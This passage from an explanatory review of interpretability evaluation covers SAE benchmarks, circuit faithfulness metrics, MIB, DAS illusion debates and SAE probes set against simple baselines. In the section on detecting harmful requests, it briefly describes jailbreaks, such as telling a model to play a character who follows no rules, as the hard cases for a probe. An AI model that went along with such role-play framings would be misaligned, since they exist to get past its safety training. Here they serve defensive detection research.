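To check validity, Chanin needed SAEs whose true quality he could calculate. He trained 35, covering five designs at seven levels of sparsity, on SynthSAEBench, the artificial data with 16,384 known features. He then built artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. A probing task might be to detect a single known feature or a combination such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098". He could not check RAVEL or automated interpretation this way, because RAVEL needs a language model to edit and automated interpretation needs real text.

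SynthSAEBench measures an SAE's true quality in two ways, by how well its latents' directions match the features and by how well its latents detect them. The table gives each test's rank correlation with each measure. Chanin counts a test as successful if it correlates with either one. For probing, the table uses tasks that combine features the SAEs had room to learn with rarer ones they probably missed.

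| Test | Correlation with direction match | Correlation with detection |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | +0.55 | +0.52 |
| Sparse probing, 16 latents | +0.82 | +0.46 |
| TPP, 10 latents | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 latents | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, 10 latents | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, 500 latents | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing did best, but it can't identify the best SAE when nearly all of them score close to the maximum. On tasks about a single feature, almost every SAE scored above 0.99 with 16 latents, even though their average direction match ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

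TPP with 10 latents had no correlation with direction match and a strongly negative one with detection. It correlated better with direction match, at +0.42, on tasks about features that the SAEs had no room to learn, which is the opposite of what a quality score should do. Karvonen and colleagues found a similar problem in 2025, when SAEs trained on a model with random weights scored higher on TPP than SAEs trained on the finished model. They cautioned against comparing TPP across models, because probes on the random model were already less accurate.

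Chanin also tested a perfect dictionary, made from the true features with their exact strengths. On SCR with 10 latents, which looks acceptable in the table, it scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This may be because the number of ablated latents is fixed. If a perfect dictionary stores the unwanted concept in one or two latents, ablating ten also removes several unrelated ones. This would also fit the results for 500 latents, where better SAEs tended to score worse.

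When Chanin changed the artificial data, the correlation between SCR and direction match ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. He considers this range too wide to be chance. But each altered dataset had only five trained SAEs and one run of the test, and the rank correlation between random orderings of five items has a standard deviation of 0.5. The perfect dictionary's poor score is stronger evidence against SCR.

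Another of Chanin's checks complicates his advice. He shuffled the dictionary of a real Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent still responded to the same text but had another latent's direction. Steering with this SAE would produce nonsense. Yet its scores on sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretation hardly changed, because these tests use only the latents' activity. But RAVEL's main score fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and SCR and TPP fell to about zero.

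So the two tests that Chanin rejects detected a badly broken dictionary, while the most reliable one missed it. Of the six tests he audited, RAVEL is the only one he recommends whose score changes with the dictionary, and SAEBench's version works only with Gemma 2 2B. On other models, researchers who follow his advice have to rely on reconstruction to check the dictionary's directions, and reconstruction can be good even when the directions are wrong.

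### Two claims from 2026

Many papers on new SAE designs still use these tests. For example, Jin and colleagues reduced absorption in BatchTopK SAEs by adding a penalty computed over many inputs together. They report that the penalty also improved SCR and TPP, and take this as a sign that the better features are useful in practice. Their SAEs are for the same layer of the same model as the SAE Chanin tested five times, and have about the same number of latents, so his thresholds should roughly apply. They don't state how many latents they ablated, so the table assumes 10.

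| Comparison | Scores | Gain | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, against BatchTopK | 0.105 and 0.035 | 0.069 | 0.031 |
| SCR, against OrtSAE | 0.105 and 0.086 | 0.019 | 0.031 |
| TPP, against BatchTopK | 0.023 and 0.005 | 0.018 | 0.039 |
| Automated interpretation, against BatchTopK | 0.924 and 0.921 | 0.003 | 0.016 |

The new design's SCR gain over BatchTopK exceeds the test's noise, and would at any setting up to 100 latents. Its gain over OrtSAE, a rival design that pushes the dictionary's directions apart, is within the noise. The TPP gain would exceed the noise only with about five or fewer latents ablated. Matryoshka SAEs scored slightly higher than the new design on both tests, but those differences are also within the noise at 10 latents. Even the one clear gain is on SCR, a test where a third of the trained SAEs outscored a perfect dictionary.

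Jin and colleagues claim only that the penalty does no significant harm to automated interpretation, which fits their evidence. They assessed 128 latents for each SAE instead of 1,000, so the true threshold is probably higher than the one in the table. Another comparison shows how single runs can mislead. Adding the penalty to a TopK SAE seemed to raise its score from 0.876 to 0.923, a gain well above the threshold. But another TopK SAE, trained without the penalty on twice as much text, scored 0.920. The extra text may explain some of that, but the first TopK SAE may also have scored low by chance.

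Jin and colleagues' best evidence comes from five training runs. Average absorption was 0.066 with the penalty, clearly lower than the 0.191 for ordinary BatchTopK, given margins of error of about 0.02 on each. OrtSAE's 0.082 is too close to 0.066 to tell which method is better. Matryoshka did clearly better than both, at 0.036, although Jin and colleagues write that their method consistently had the best absorption score. Automated interpretation showed no difference between the new method and BatchTopK. There is therefore good evidence that the penalty reduces absorption, but the claim that this helps with practical tasks relies on two tests that Chanin advises against.

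*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) makes a broader claim on less evidence. Its method requires the dot product of each latent's encoder direction and dictionary direction to equal one. The abstract reports "Pareto improvements on the SAEBench benchmarks", which would normally mean doing at least as well on every measure and better on some. But apart from reconstruction, the only SAEBench test in the paper is SCR.

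On Pythia 160M, the new method had higher SCR scores at every sparsity level. On Gemma 2 2B, it was slightly behind with about 110 active latents or fewer and ahead with more. Brzozowski and Chung suggest that alignment helps more as the SAE has to become more selective, but the Gemma scores show the opposite, since an SAE with more active latents is less selective. They present the scores as curves without margins of error and don't say how many latents they ablated, so readers can't compare the gains with a threshold. They have better support for their other results, including higher reconstruction and almost no dead latents.

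*Aligned Training* appeared in the same month as the audit, so Brzozowski and Chung could hardly have followed the audit's advice. But both papers could have reported the number of ablated latents without it, and a year earlier Karvonen and colleagues had recommended comparisons across several levels of sparsity.

### Better benchmarks

The audit also has limits. Chanin's results on training and on closely related designs come from a single language model, with three training runs per design, the minimum for separating the effects of seed and design. He trained the very different SAEs only once each. The validity tests use one kind of artificial data, which Chanin helped to create and which is built on the assumption that every feature is a direction. He also left out the absorption test, on which Matryoshka SAEs have their clearest advantage. The audit does not overturn that advantage or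 the general finding that SAEBench can separate very different designs.

Chanin believes the field can solve its benchmarking problem. He has some evidence from sae-probes, which measures the same thing as sparse probing but uses 113 datasets and trains the probes more carefully. With these changes, the smallest reliable difference for one latent fell from 0.035 to 0.004. He suggests making similar changes to the other tests and, for automated interpretation, scoring a fixed set of latents instead of a random one. When he scored the same 1,000 latents every time, the standard deviation fell from 0.004 to 0.002. It is less obvious how to choose matching latents in two different SAEs, since separate training runs often produce different latents.

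Karvonen and colleagues have invited others to contribute new tests to SAEBench, and researchers are also proposing alternatives, such as *CE-Bench* (2025). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso offer SynthSAEBench as a minimum standard. An SAE design that can't find features in artificial data built to suit SAEs probably won't find them in a language model, though finding them in the artificial data doesn't guarantee that it will work on a language model.

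More datasets will make the scores steadier, but they can only cover concepts that somebody has thought to label. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that such tests examine a small fraction of an SAE's latents. The DeepMind team came to value SAEs mainly for finding things nobody had thought to look for, which a benchmark of labelled concepts doesn't measure. Automated interpretation samples latents without regard to labels, but it gives higher scores to latents that are easy to describe, even if the descriptions reveal nothing new.

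## Whether a circuit's score shows that the circuit is right

Someone who proposes a circuit claims that specific parts of the network, connected in a specific way, produce a behaviour. This is a bolder claim than someone makes by training an SAE. Researchers usually test it by disabling the rest of the network and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. The score depends heavily on how they disable the rest, and several incompatible explanations can all get a perfect score.

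### How researchers find and score a circuit

Researchers begin with a narrow behaviour that they can score automatically. The most studied is indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model completes a sentence such as "Anna and Tom had lunch, and Tom handed the bill to" with "Anna". The usual score is the logit difference. A logit is the raw number a model gives each possible next token before converting them all into probabilities. If "Anna" gets 15 and "Tom" gets 11, the logit difference is 4, so the model gives "Anna" about 55 times the probability of "Tom" (e⁴).

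They then write a second version of each sentence that changes something the behaviour depends on, for example by using three different names so that none repeats. They run the model on the original sentence but give one component the activation it had on the altered sentence. This swap is called activation patching. If the logit difference drops a lot, the component matters. After testing every component, they keep the ones with large effects as the proposed circuit, ablate everything else at once, and compute the circuit's faithfulness:

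faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is task performance, such as the logit difference, C is the circuit, M is the whole model, and ∅ is the "empty circuit", the model with every component ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than the empty circuit.

Suppose the whole model has a logit difference of 4. Researchers ablate the parts outside a circuit by setting them to their average values. The circuit gets 3.2 and the empty circuit gets 0, so faithfulness is 3.2 / 4, or 0.8. Then they ablate the same parts by swapping in activations from sentences where the other name is correct. The circuit gets 1.5 and the empty circuit gets −1, which favors the wrong name. Faithfulness is now (1.5 + 1) / (4 + 1), or 0.5, for the same circuit in the same model.

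### How much the choice of ablation matters

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that anyone testing a circuit has to make:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them
- what values to put in place of the originals
- whether to ablate at every token or only at some
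- whether to damage a working run or repair a damaged one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

Miller and colleagues' main example is the 2022 circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 Small. Its discoverers reported that it recovered 87 percent of the model's logit difference, dividing the circuit's score by the model's without subtracting a floor. The score rose substantially when Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of whole components. It fell when they replaced activations with those from other sentences instead of averages, and when they ablated at every token. Some combinations gave scores below 0, which means the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. The version that best matched the original hypothesis, with connections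 ablated only at the specified tokens, had a median score well above 100 percent.

A circuit's score even depends on whether the percentage is calculated before or after averaging across sentences. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.5, or 80 percent. Calculating the percentage for each sentence first gives 50 and 200 percent, which average to 125. The 2022 study averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they calculated the percentages first. They also found that scores varied widely between sentences, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average but match it poorly on many individual sentences.

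The method used to remove a connection also affects which circuit researchers find. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so the algorithm is known exactly. One such network computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its attention heads uses a connection from the input only to get each token's position. Setting the connection to zero destroys this information, so the connection has to be in the circuit. If researchers instead replace its activation with one from another input, nothing changes, because token positions are the same in every input, and the connection can be left out.

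Earlier researchers had used three search methods based on swapped activations but judged the results against the zero-ablation circuit, and all three methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for the search and the answer, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. For IOI, zero ablation suits someone who wants the circuit to include whatever makes the model predict a name next, while mean ablation suits someone who only wants to know how the model picks which name.

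### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, the test that Gao favours for circuits, also checks what researchers say each part does, by making every swap that their explanation allows. In the IOI circuit, for instance, certain attention heads in the middle layers are supposed to signal whether the repeated name came first or second. If a head signals only this, its activation on one sentence should be interchangeable with its activation on any other sentence where the repeated name is in the same position. Chan and colleagues, who developed the method, choose the replacement sentences at random. For parts that are irrelevant under the explanation, the replacement activations can come from any sentence.

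The method also treats each path from input to output separately, so one head can receive different replacements on different paths. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Miller and colleagues left this kind of test out of their experiments because it is often impractical.

The score runs from 0 percent, when the scrubbed model does no better than one given random inputs throughout, to 100 percent, when scrubbing does not hurt performance. The researchers who proposed it were unsure what scores such as 20 or 50 percent meant. Suppose, for example, that the model's logit difference is always 4. Under one explanation, scrubbing leaves it at 4 on half the sentences and reduces it to 0 on the rest. Under another, scrubbing reduces it to 2 on every sentence. Both explanations score 50 percent, but the first is completely right about half the sentences and useless for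 the others, while the second leaves the model choosing the correct name every time.

An explanation can also score high because it rules out very little. If it treats every detail of every activation as important, it permits no swaps and scores 100 percent. Readers therefore have to consider a score together with how much the explanation rules out.

### Comparing circuit methods on MIB

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) fixed many of these choices so that researchers could compare methods fairly. The benchmark has two tracks, one for finding circuits and one for locating a single intermediate quantity, such as the carried digit in a sum. Its four main tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The second track also uses RAVEL, the test in which researchers try to change one fact about a city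 without changing others.

The five models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and a small network trained to contain a known IOI circuit. Everyone uses the same pairs of original and altered inputs. Final scores come from a private test set, which for IOI contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

Since a circuit containing the whole model is perfectly faithful, a method should also keep its circuits small. MIB measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the model's connections to all of them, and calculates two scores. The performance ratio is the average faithfulness across sizes, and the model distance is the average gap between faithfulness and 1. If faithfulness is 0.6 over half the range and 1.4 over the other half, the performance ratio is 1.0, the same as if every circuit were perfectly faithful, but the model distance is 0.4.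 A high performance ratio means that the circuits do the task well, possibly better than the model, whereas a low model distance means that they behave like the model, including its tendencies towards the wrong answer.

Patching every connection separately takes too long in a large model, so most methods estimate the effects. Attribution patching multiplies the change in an activation by the slope of the score at the starting point. If the score is a² and a changes from 3 to 1, the true effect is −8. The slope at 3 is 6, so attribution patching estimates 6 × −2, or −12. Integrated gradients improve the estimate by averaging the slope at several points between the starting and final values. The average slope here is 4, which gives the correct effect of 4 × −2, or −8. Mueller and colleagues tested two versions of integrated gradients, one that varies the model's inputs and one that varies its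 activations.

The version that varies inputs did best on average across both scores, though several others came close. The table shows some of the model distance results on IOI, where lower is better. For the network with a known circuit, the last column gives the chance that a method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Distance, GPT-2 Small | Distance, Qwen 2.5 | Known circuit |
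|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, averages | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching, swaps | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |

Patching each connection gave the most faithful circuits on GPT-2 Small but ranked the known circuit's connections worse than a random ordering did. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this method may have done worse because it used fewer examples. It also measures the effect of removing one connection at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together.

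Attribution patching found much more faithful circuits when it used swapped activations than when it used averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this because MIB also tests circuits with swapped activations. But the version that used averages was slightly better at recovering the known circuit, so at least some of the advantage in faithfulness seems to come from using the same kind of activations as the test.

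These results come from only one small network with one circuit. Random rankings should score about 0.5 but scored 0.44, so gaps of a few hundredths in the last column may mean little. Still, all the estimation methods in the table did far better than random on both measures, which supports Mueller and colleagues' conclusion that the field has made real progress.

### Locating variables inside a model

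For the second track, researchers write down an algorithm the model might be using and look for its variables among the activations. They might hypothesize, for example, that the model adds two numbers by carrying the one. The carry is 1 in 17 + 25 and 0 in 30 + 47. If researchers have found where the model stores the carry, they can run the model on 17 + 25 and insert the stored carry from 30 + 47, which should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the percentage of such swaps that have the predicted effect.

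Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns where to make the swap. It rotates the activation space and exchanges only a few of the rotated dimensions between two inputs. Training adjusts the rotation so that the model's answers after a swap match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible.

MIB compares DAS with methods that select from a ready-made set of directions, including SAE latents and neurons. Mueller and colleagues use "neuron" for any single position in an activation. A learned mask determines which latents or neurons to swap. The table gives accuracy on Gemma 2 2B, averaged over layers.

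| Variable | DAS | Neurons | SAE latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, colour questions | 79 | 56 | 48 | 43 |
| Position of the answer, science questions | 76 | 63 | 54 | 43 |
| Country of a city | 57 | 50 | 48 | 49 |
| Continent of a city | 75 | 63 | 64 | 48 |
| Carried digit | 31 | 33 | 32 | 30 |

DAS usually did best, as expected, since it is the only method whose directions are trained for the variable in question. Comparing SAE latents with neurons is fairer, because both use the same procedure to choose from a fixed set. The latents were almost never better than the neurons and were often clearly worse. When Mueller and colleagues looked only at the best layer, the latents did slightly better in some cases, such as 70 against 65 for the continent of a city. The SAEs came from the public Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections, so newer designs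 might do better. Like the labelled concepts in SAEBench, these variables are ones that researchers had already thought of.

The poor results for the carried digit are hard to interpret. The methods may have failed to find the variable, the model may store it in a form they can't detect, or the model may add numbers without carrying, in which case the hypothesis is wrong.

### What the shared task added

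The organisers of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used MIB for a public competition in 2025. Three teams entered eight circuit methods, and one team entered two methods for locating variables (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

Mondorf and colleagues averaged the rankings from three attribution methods and a learned mask. Their hybrid had the best performance ratio on all three model and task combinations they entered. On IOI with GPT-2 Small it scored 2.43, compared with 2.30 for MIB's best method. Scores this far above 1 mean that the circuits favoured the correct answer much more strongly than the model did. This can happen when a circuit leaves out parts that push towards the wrong answer, so such a high score doesn't show that the circuit explains the model especially well.

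Nikankin and colleagues removed connections whose estimated effect switched between helpful and harmful across samples of the training data. They also controlled the balance of helpful and harmful connections, and replaced the usual step-by-step selection with an optimisation over the whole circuit. Their model distance matched or slightly beat MIB's best methods on most IOI models, but was worse than ordinary attribution patching on the colour questions with Llama, at 0.45 against 0.09. Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths instead of single connections. Their method tied for the best distance on IOI with GPT-2 Small, at 0.02, but gave 0.57 with Qwen.

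Arad and colleagues conclude that no circuit method clearly won. Many of the gaps between methods are small compared with the variation between test sets. On the colour questions with Qwen, the distance for integrated gradients over inputs was 0.14 on MIB's public test set and 0.08 on the private one. With Gemma, it was 0.02 on the public set and 0.06 on the private one. Each test set contains only 50 colour questions, so a lead of a few hundredths on them could easily be luck.

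The gains in locating variables were larger. Hirlimann and colleagues added nonlinear functions to DAS during training. On Llama, accuracy rose from 58 to 70 percent for a city's country and from 75 to 84 percent for its continent, but didn't improve for the carried digit. The simpler of their two versions did about as well as the one with an extra network inside it, so the improvement probably doesn't depend on much added flexibility. But Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method can find variables that the model doesn't contain, and they ask for more controls.

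### Several perfect explanations for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation of a network could get a perfect score. They trained tiny networks on logical functions such as exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Their XOR network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it was small enough for them to check every possible circuit instead of relying on a search method that might miss some.

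Many different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error. For a given circuit, several descriptions of what its neurons computed fitted equally well. When the search started from an algorithm instead, different algorithms achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy in the same network, and a single algorithm could achieve it in several places.

The same function can be computed in different ways. XOR, for example, can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". If researchers want to know which intermediate steps a network takes, two explanations with different steps can't both be the whole answer. But Méloux and colleagues suggest that someone who only wants to predict or control the network may not need a unique explanation.

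Networks of this size could be unusually ambiguous, because so few inputs are available to tell explanations apart. A language model can be tested on far more inputs, but it also has far more possible circuits, too many to check them all. Large models also often contain backup components. If either of two routes can produce an answer, a circuit that includes only one of them can pass the usual test.

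### Whether the search creates what it finds

Distributed alignment search (DAS) raises another concern because it trains its directions to have the predicted effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that DAS can succeed by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

One example is a network that copies its input. An input x produces three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second value plus the third, which equals x. The first value varies with x but has no effect on the output. In normal use, the output comes entirely from the third value, because the second is always 0, although it could affect the output if it changed.

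An input of 1 gives the activation (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). If we swap part of the second activation into the first along a direction halfway between the first two values, the difference of 4 in the first value is split equally between the two, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1, or 5, the same as if the swap had replaced the third value. The swap carries information from the first value, which doesn't affect the output, into the second, which does but is normally 0.

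In GPT-2 Small, an MLP's second matrix reduces 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the MLP's activation have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for the position of the repeated name in an MLP that the 2022 circuit study had found unimportant. Swapping activations along the direction it found reduced the logit difference by 47 percent on average. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output, the reduction was only 14 percent. In the residual stream, where they had independent reasons to expect the information to be, removing the corresponding part made little difference.

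Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defended DAS, which several of them had helped develop. They applied the same check to the third value in the copying network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. After they removed the part that can't affect the output, the swap moved the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. By this check, the correct answer would count as an illusion. They argue that a network's activations can extend into dimensions that later layers ignore, so a good direction can too.

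They also found the GPT-2 evidence weak, because swapping along the MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4 percent of the time, which they would read as a failure to find anything. They point out that lowering the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference without changing the answer.

This criticism of the measure is fair, but the model is usually much more confident than that. Its average logit difference on IOI is about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. Cutting the difference by 47 percent lowers the odds to about 6 to 1, which is a substantial change. Makelov and colleagues add that several components often contribute to the same task, so a component that shifts the odds this much can matter even if it never changes the answer on its own.

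The two groups agree about more than the word "illusion" suggests. Neither thinks that one successful swap proves that a model uses a direction. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and also found about 4 percent accuracy in the MLP, compared with 70 percent in the residual stream. They criticised a second experiment, on factual recall, because it trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction might only return the answer it was trained to return.

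*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem becomes much worse without the restriction to linear directions. DAS rotates the activations before swapping part of them. The paper proves that if researchers can replace the rotation with any reversible function, they can perfectly match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs it.

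The theorem's other main assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input, that some activation at each layer can produce each output, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's steps. An activation then identifies the input exactly. An unrestricted function can recover the input from the activation, compute the value the algorithm would have, and put that value wherever the swap will occur. After the swap, it can produce an activation that leads to the required answer. The function therefore computes the answer, and the network only turns that activation into an output.

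In practice, flexible functions can appear to find an algorithm even in a network that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues trained such functions to find an IOI algorithm in Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights. When they used only rotations, as in ordinary DAS, accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. This suggests that the restriction helps, but rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned some of the task too.

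Flexible functions don't always succeed. In a small network that compares pairs of inputs, none of the methods located a copy of the first input, and accuracy stayed near 50 percent. The theorem guarantees that a suitable function exists, but training may not find it. Researchers who want to allow for nonlinear features still have no agreed rule for how flexible the function may be.

### Controls and known circuits

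*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares these problems with crises in other sciences. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis tested so many points in the brain without correcting for chance that it found some that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. Psychology had a similar problem in its replication crisis, when many published findings turned out to be false positives. Psychologists responded with larger samples, corrections for multiple tests, and preregistration, which means publishing the plan for an analysis before carrying it out.

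The paper's equivalent of the dead salmon is a language model with random weights. When the model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, a probe on its activations could predict better than chance whether a review was positive. Even random weights pass on some information about the words in a sentence, so the probe's result isn't meaningless. But a successful probe isn't evidence that a model learned to represent sentiment, or that it uses such a representation.

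The obvious control is to run the same method on a copy of the network with random weights and count only the difference between the two results. When Méloux and colleagues did this for probes, some of the apparent discoveries disappeared and others became much weaker. The control would also detect the problem with the flexible functions that found an IOI algorithm in untrained models, and it is similar to using partly random SAEs to check SAE scores. But Méloux and colleagues call it a very low bar. A trained network can score higher than a random one and still have several explanations that fit equally well. They recommend stating exactly which questions an explanation is supposed to answer and reporting how many other explanations fit the evidence.

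Testing on new examples is another check. When Sutter and colleagues tested their flexible functions on names that weren't in the training data, accuracy was low, so the functions had relied on the particular names they were trained on. MIB's private IOI test set also uses new names, so this kind of memorising should improve scores less. However, nobody entered a nonlinear method for IOI in the shared task, so its results don't show whether such methods would pass.

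Neither check can confirm that a circuit is the one a network uses. To confirm that, researchers need networks whose circuits they already know. InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues published in 2024, is a set of such networks, and it inspired the fifth model in MIB. Tests on that model revealed that patching each connection produced a poor ranking, even though the method's faithfulness on GPT-2 Small was excellent.

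Furman's doubt about whether such networks resemble real models applies here too. Mueller and colleagues note that the tasks in InterpBench are fairly simple because people designed the circuits by hand. A hand-designed circuit probably has fewer backup routes and less overlap between functions than one that emerged from ordinary training. Researchers also still have to choose an ablation method when the circuit is known. In the Tracr network, even the correct answer depended on whether they set a connection to zero or swapped its activation.

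## Whether interpretability tools beat simple baselines

Researchers can check whether an interpretability tool does a practical job better than a simple baseline, even though no one can yet confirm that a circuit found in a large model is the one the model uses. For detecting something, the baseline is usually a plain classifier. For changing a model's behaviour, it is a prompt. Between January and March 2025, three groups compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with baselines like these, and the SAEs did worse each time. This may be because the SAEs were poor, because researchers used them badly, or because the tasks didn't suit them.

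### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on detecting whether a user is asking for help with something harmful, a task that can be described without mentioning interpretability. The difficult cases involve jailbreaks, pieces of text meant to get a model past its safety training, such as an instruction to play a character who follows no rules.

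The team expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in an activation, so it may pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A probe that can use only a few SAE latents, such as those for danger or violence, should pick up fewer of them.

They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, including two jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

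On the unfamiliar prompts, a linear probe on Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 0.999, where 1 is perfect. A probe on the best single SAE latent could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

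The SAEs themselves are partly responsible. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, the probe's AUC fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The reconstruction had lost information that mattered most on unfamiliar prompts.

But Smith and colleagues also became less sure that even a perfect SAE should beat the baseline. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, and a good SAE represents accidental patterns as well as real ones. The baseline was also nearly perfect on this task, so an SAE could hardly improve on it.

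The SAEs did help in one way that the scores don't show, by exposing unintended differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts. One of the latents that best separated the two groups responded to question marks. It separated them because only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team removed this and similar differences before the final comparison, so the linear probes benefited too.

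### Probing on 113 datasets

A single task can be a bad match for a method, so *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) uses 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five ordinary kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations.

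With so many SAEs and tasks, some SAE probes will beat the baselines by luck, and a researcher who reports only those cases can make the method look good. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore picked the method for each task that did best on separate validation data, then recorded its test score. They did this first with only the baselines, then with SAE probes added to the options. If SAE probes are useful, adding them should raise the average test score. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly.

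They then tried conditions in which they thought readable latents might help more:

- **Scarce data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Class imbalance:** one class made up as little as 5 percent of the data.
- **Label noise:** up to half of the training labels had been flipped.
- **Shifted data:** the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance by being in another language.

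SAE probes gave no overall advantage in any of them. (For noisy labels and shifted data, where validation scores are a poor guide, the comparison was directly between an SAE probe and logistic regression, a standard linear classifier.)

One of the failures on shifted data occurred because a latent that detected the phrase "living room" responded strongly to the English phrase but not at all to its French translation. The latent's AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the text from English into French. A person reading its label, "mentions of living rooms", would not have expected this.

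Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting biology-related misuse. That work combined each latent's activity across all the tokens in a prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they also combined tokens, SAE probes beat last-token baselines on 19.6 percent of datasets, up from 2.2 percent. They then added a baseline probe that also uses all the tokens and learns how much weight to give each one. The SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7 percent, which means that more than half of the apparent wins had come from a weak baseline.

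They also tested eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Probes using the newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

The study is strong evidence against using SAEs as general-purpose classifiers. It is weaker evidence about whether the latents are real features, because even the model's true features might give only a small advantage over a classifier trained directly on the task, as Kantamneni and colleagues note. MIB compared SAE latents with neurons instead of trained classifiers and also found that the latents were almost never better at locating a model's variables.

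### Steering on AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) tested steering as well as detection, using 500 concepts taken from labels that a language model had written for latents in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs. In principle this favours SAEs, because every concept should have its own latent. Methods that need training examples were given 144 per concept, half of which contained the concept.

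In the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions while the method tries to work the concept into the answer. A language model then gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 gets the harmonic mean of those ratings, 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. A 0 on any rating makes the overall score 0, so a method can't score well by filling the answer with the concept and ignoring the question. Wu and colleagues used five instructions to choose the best steering strength for each concept, then scored that strength on five others.

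The table gives averages for two sizes of Gemma 2. Difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training only a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1, the team's own method, trains one direction for both detection and steering.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
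| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
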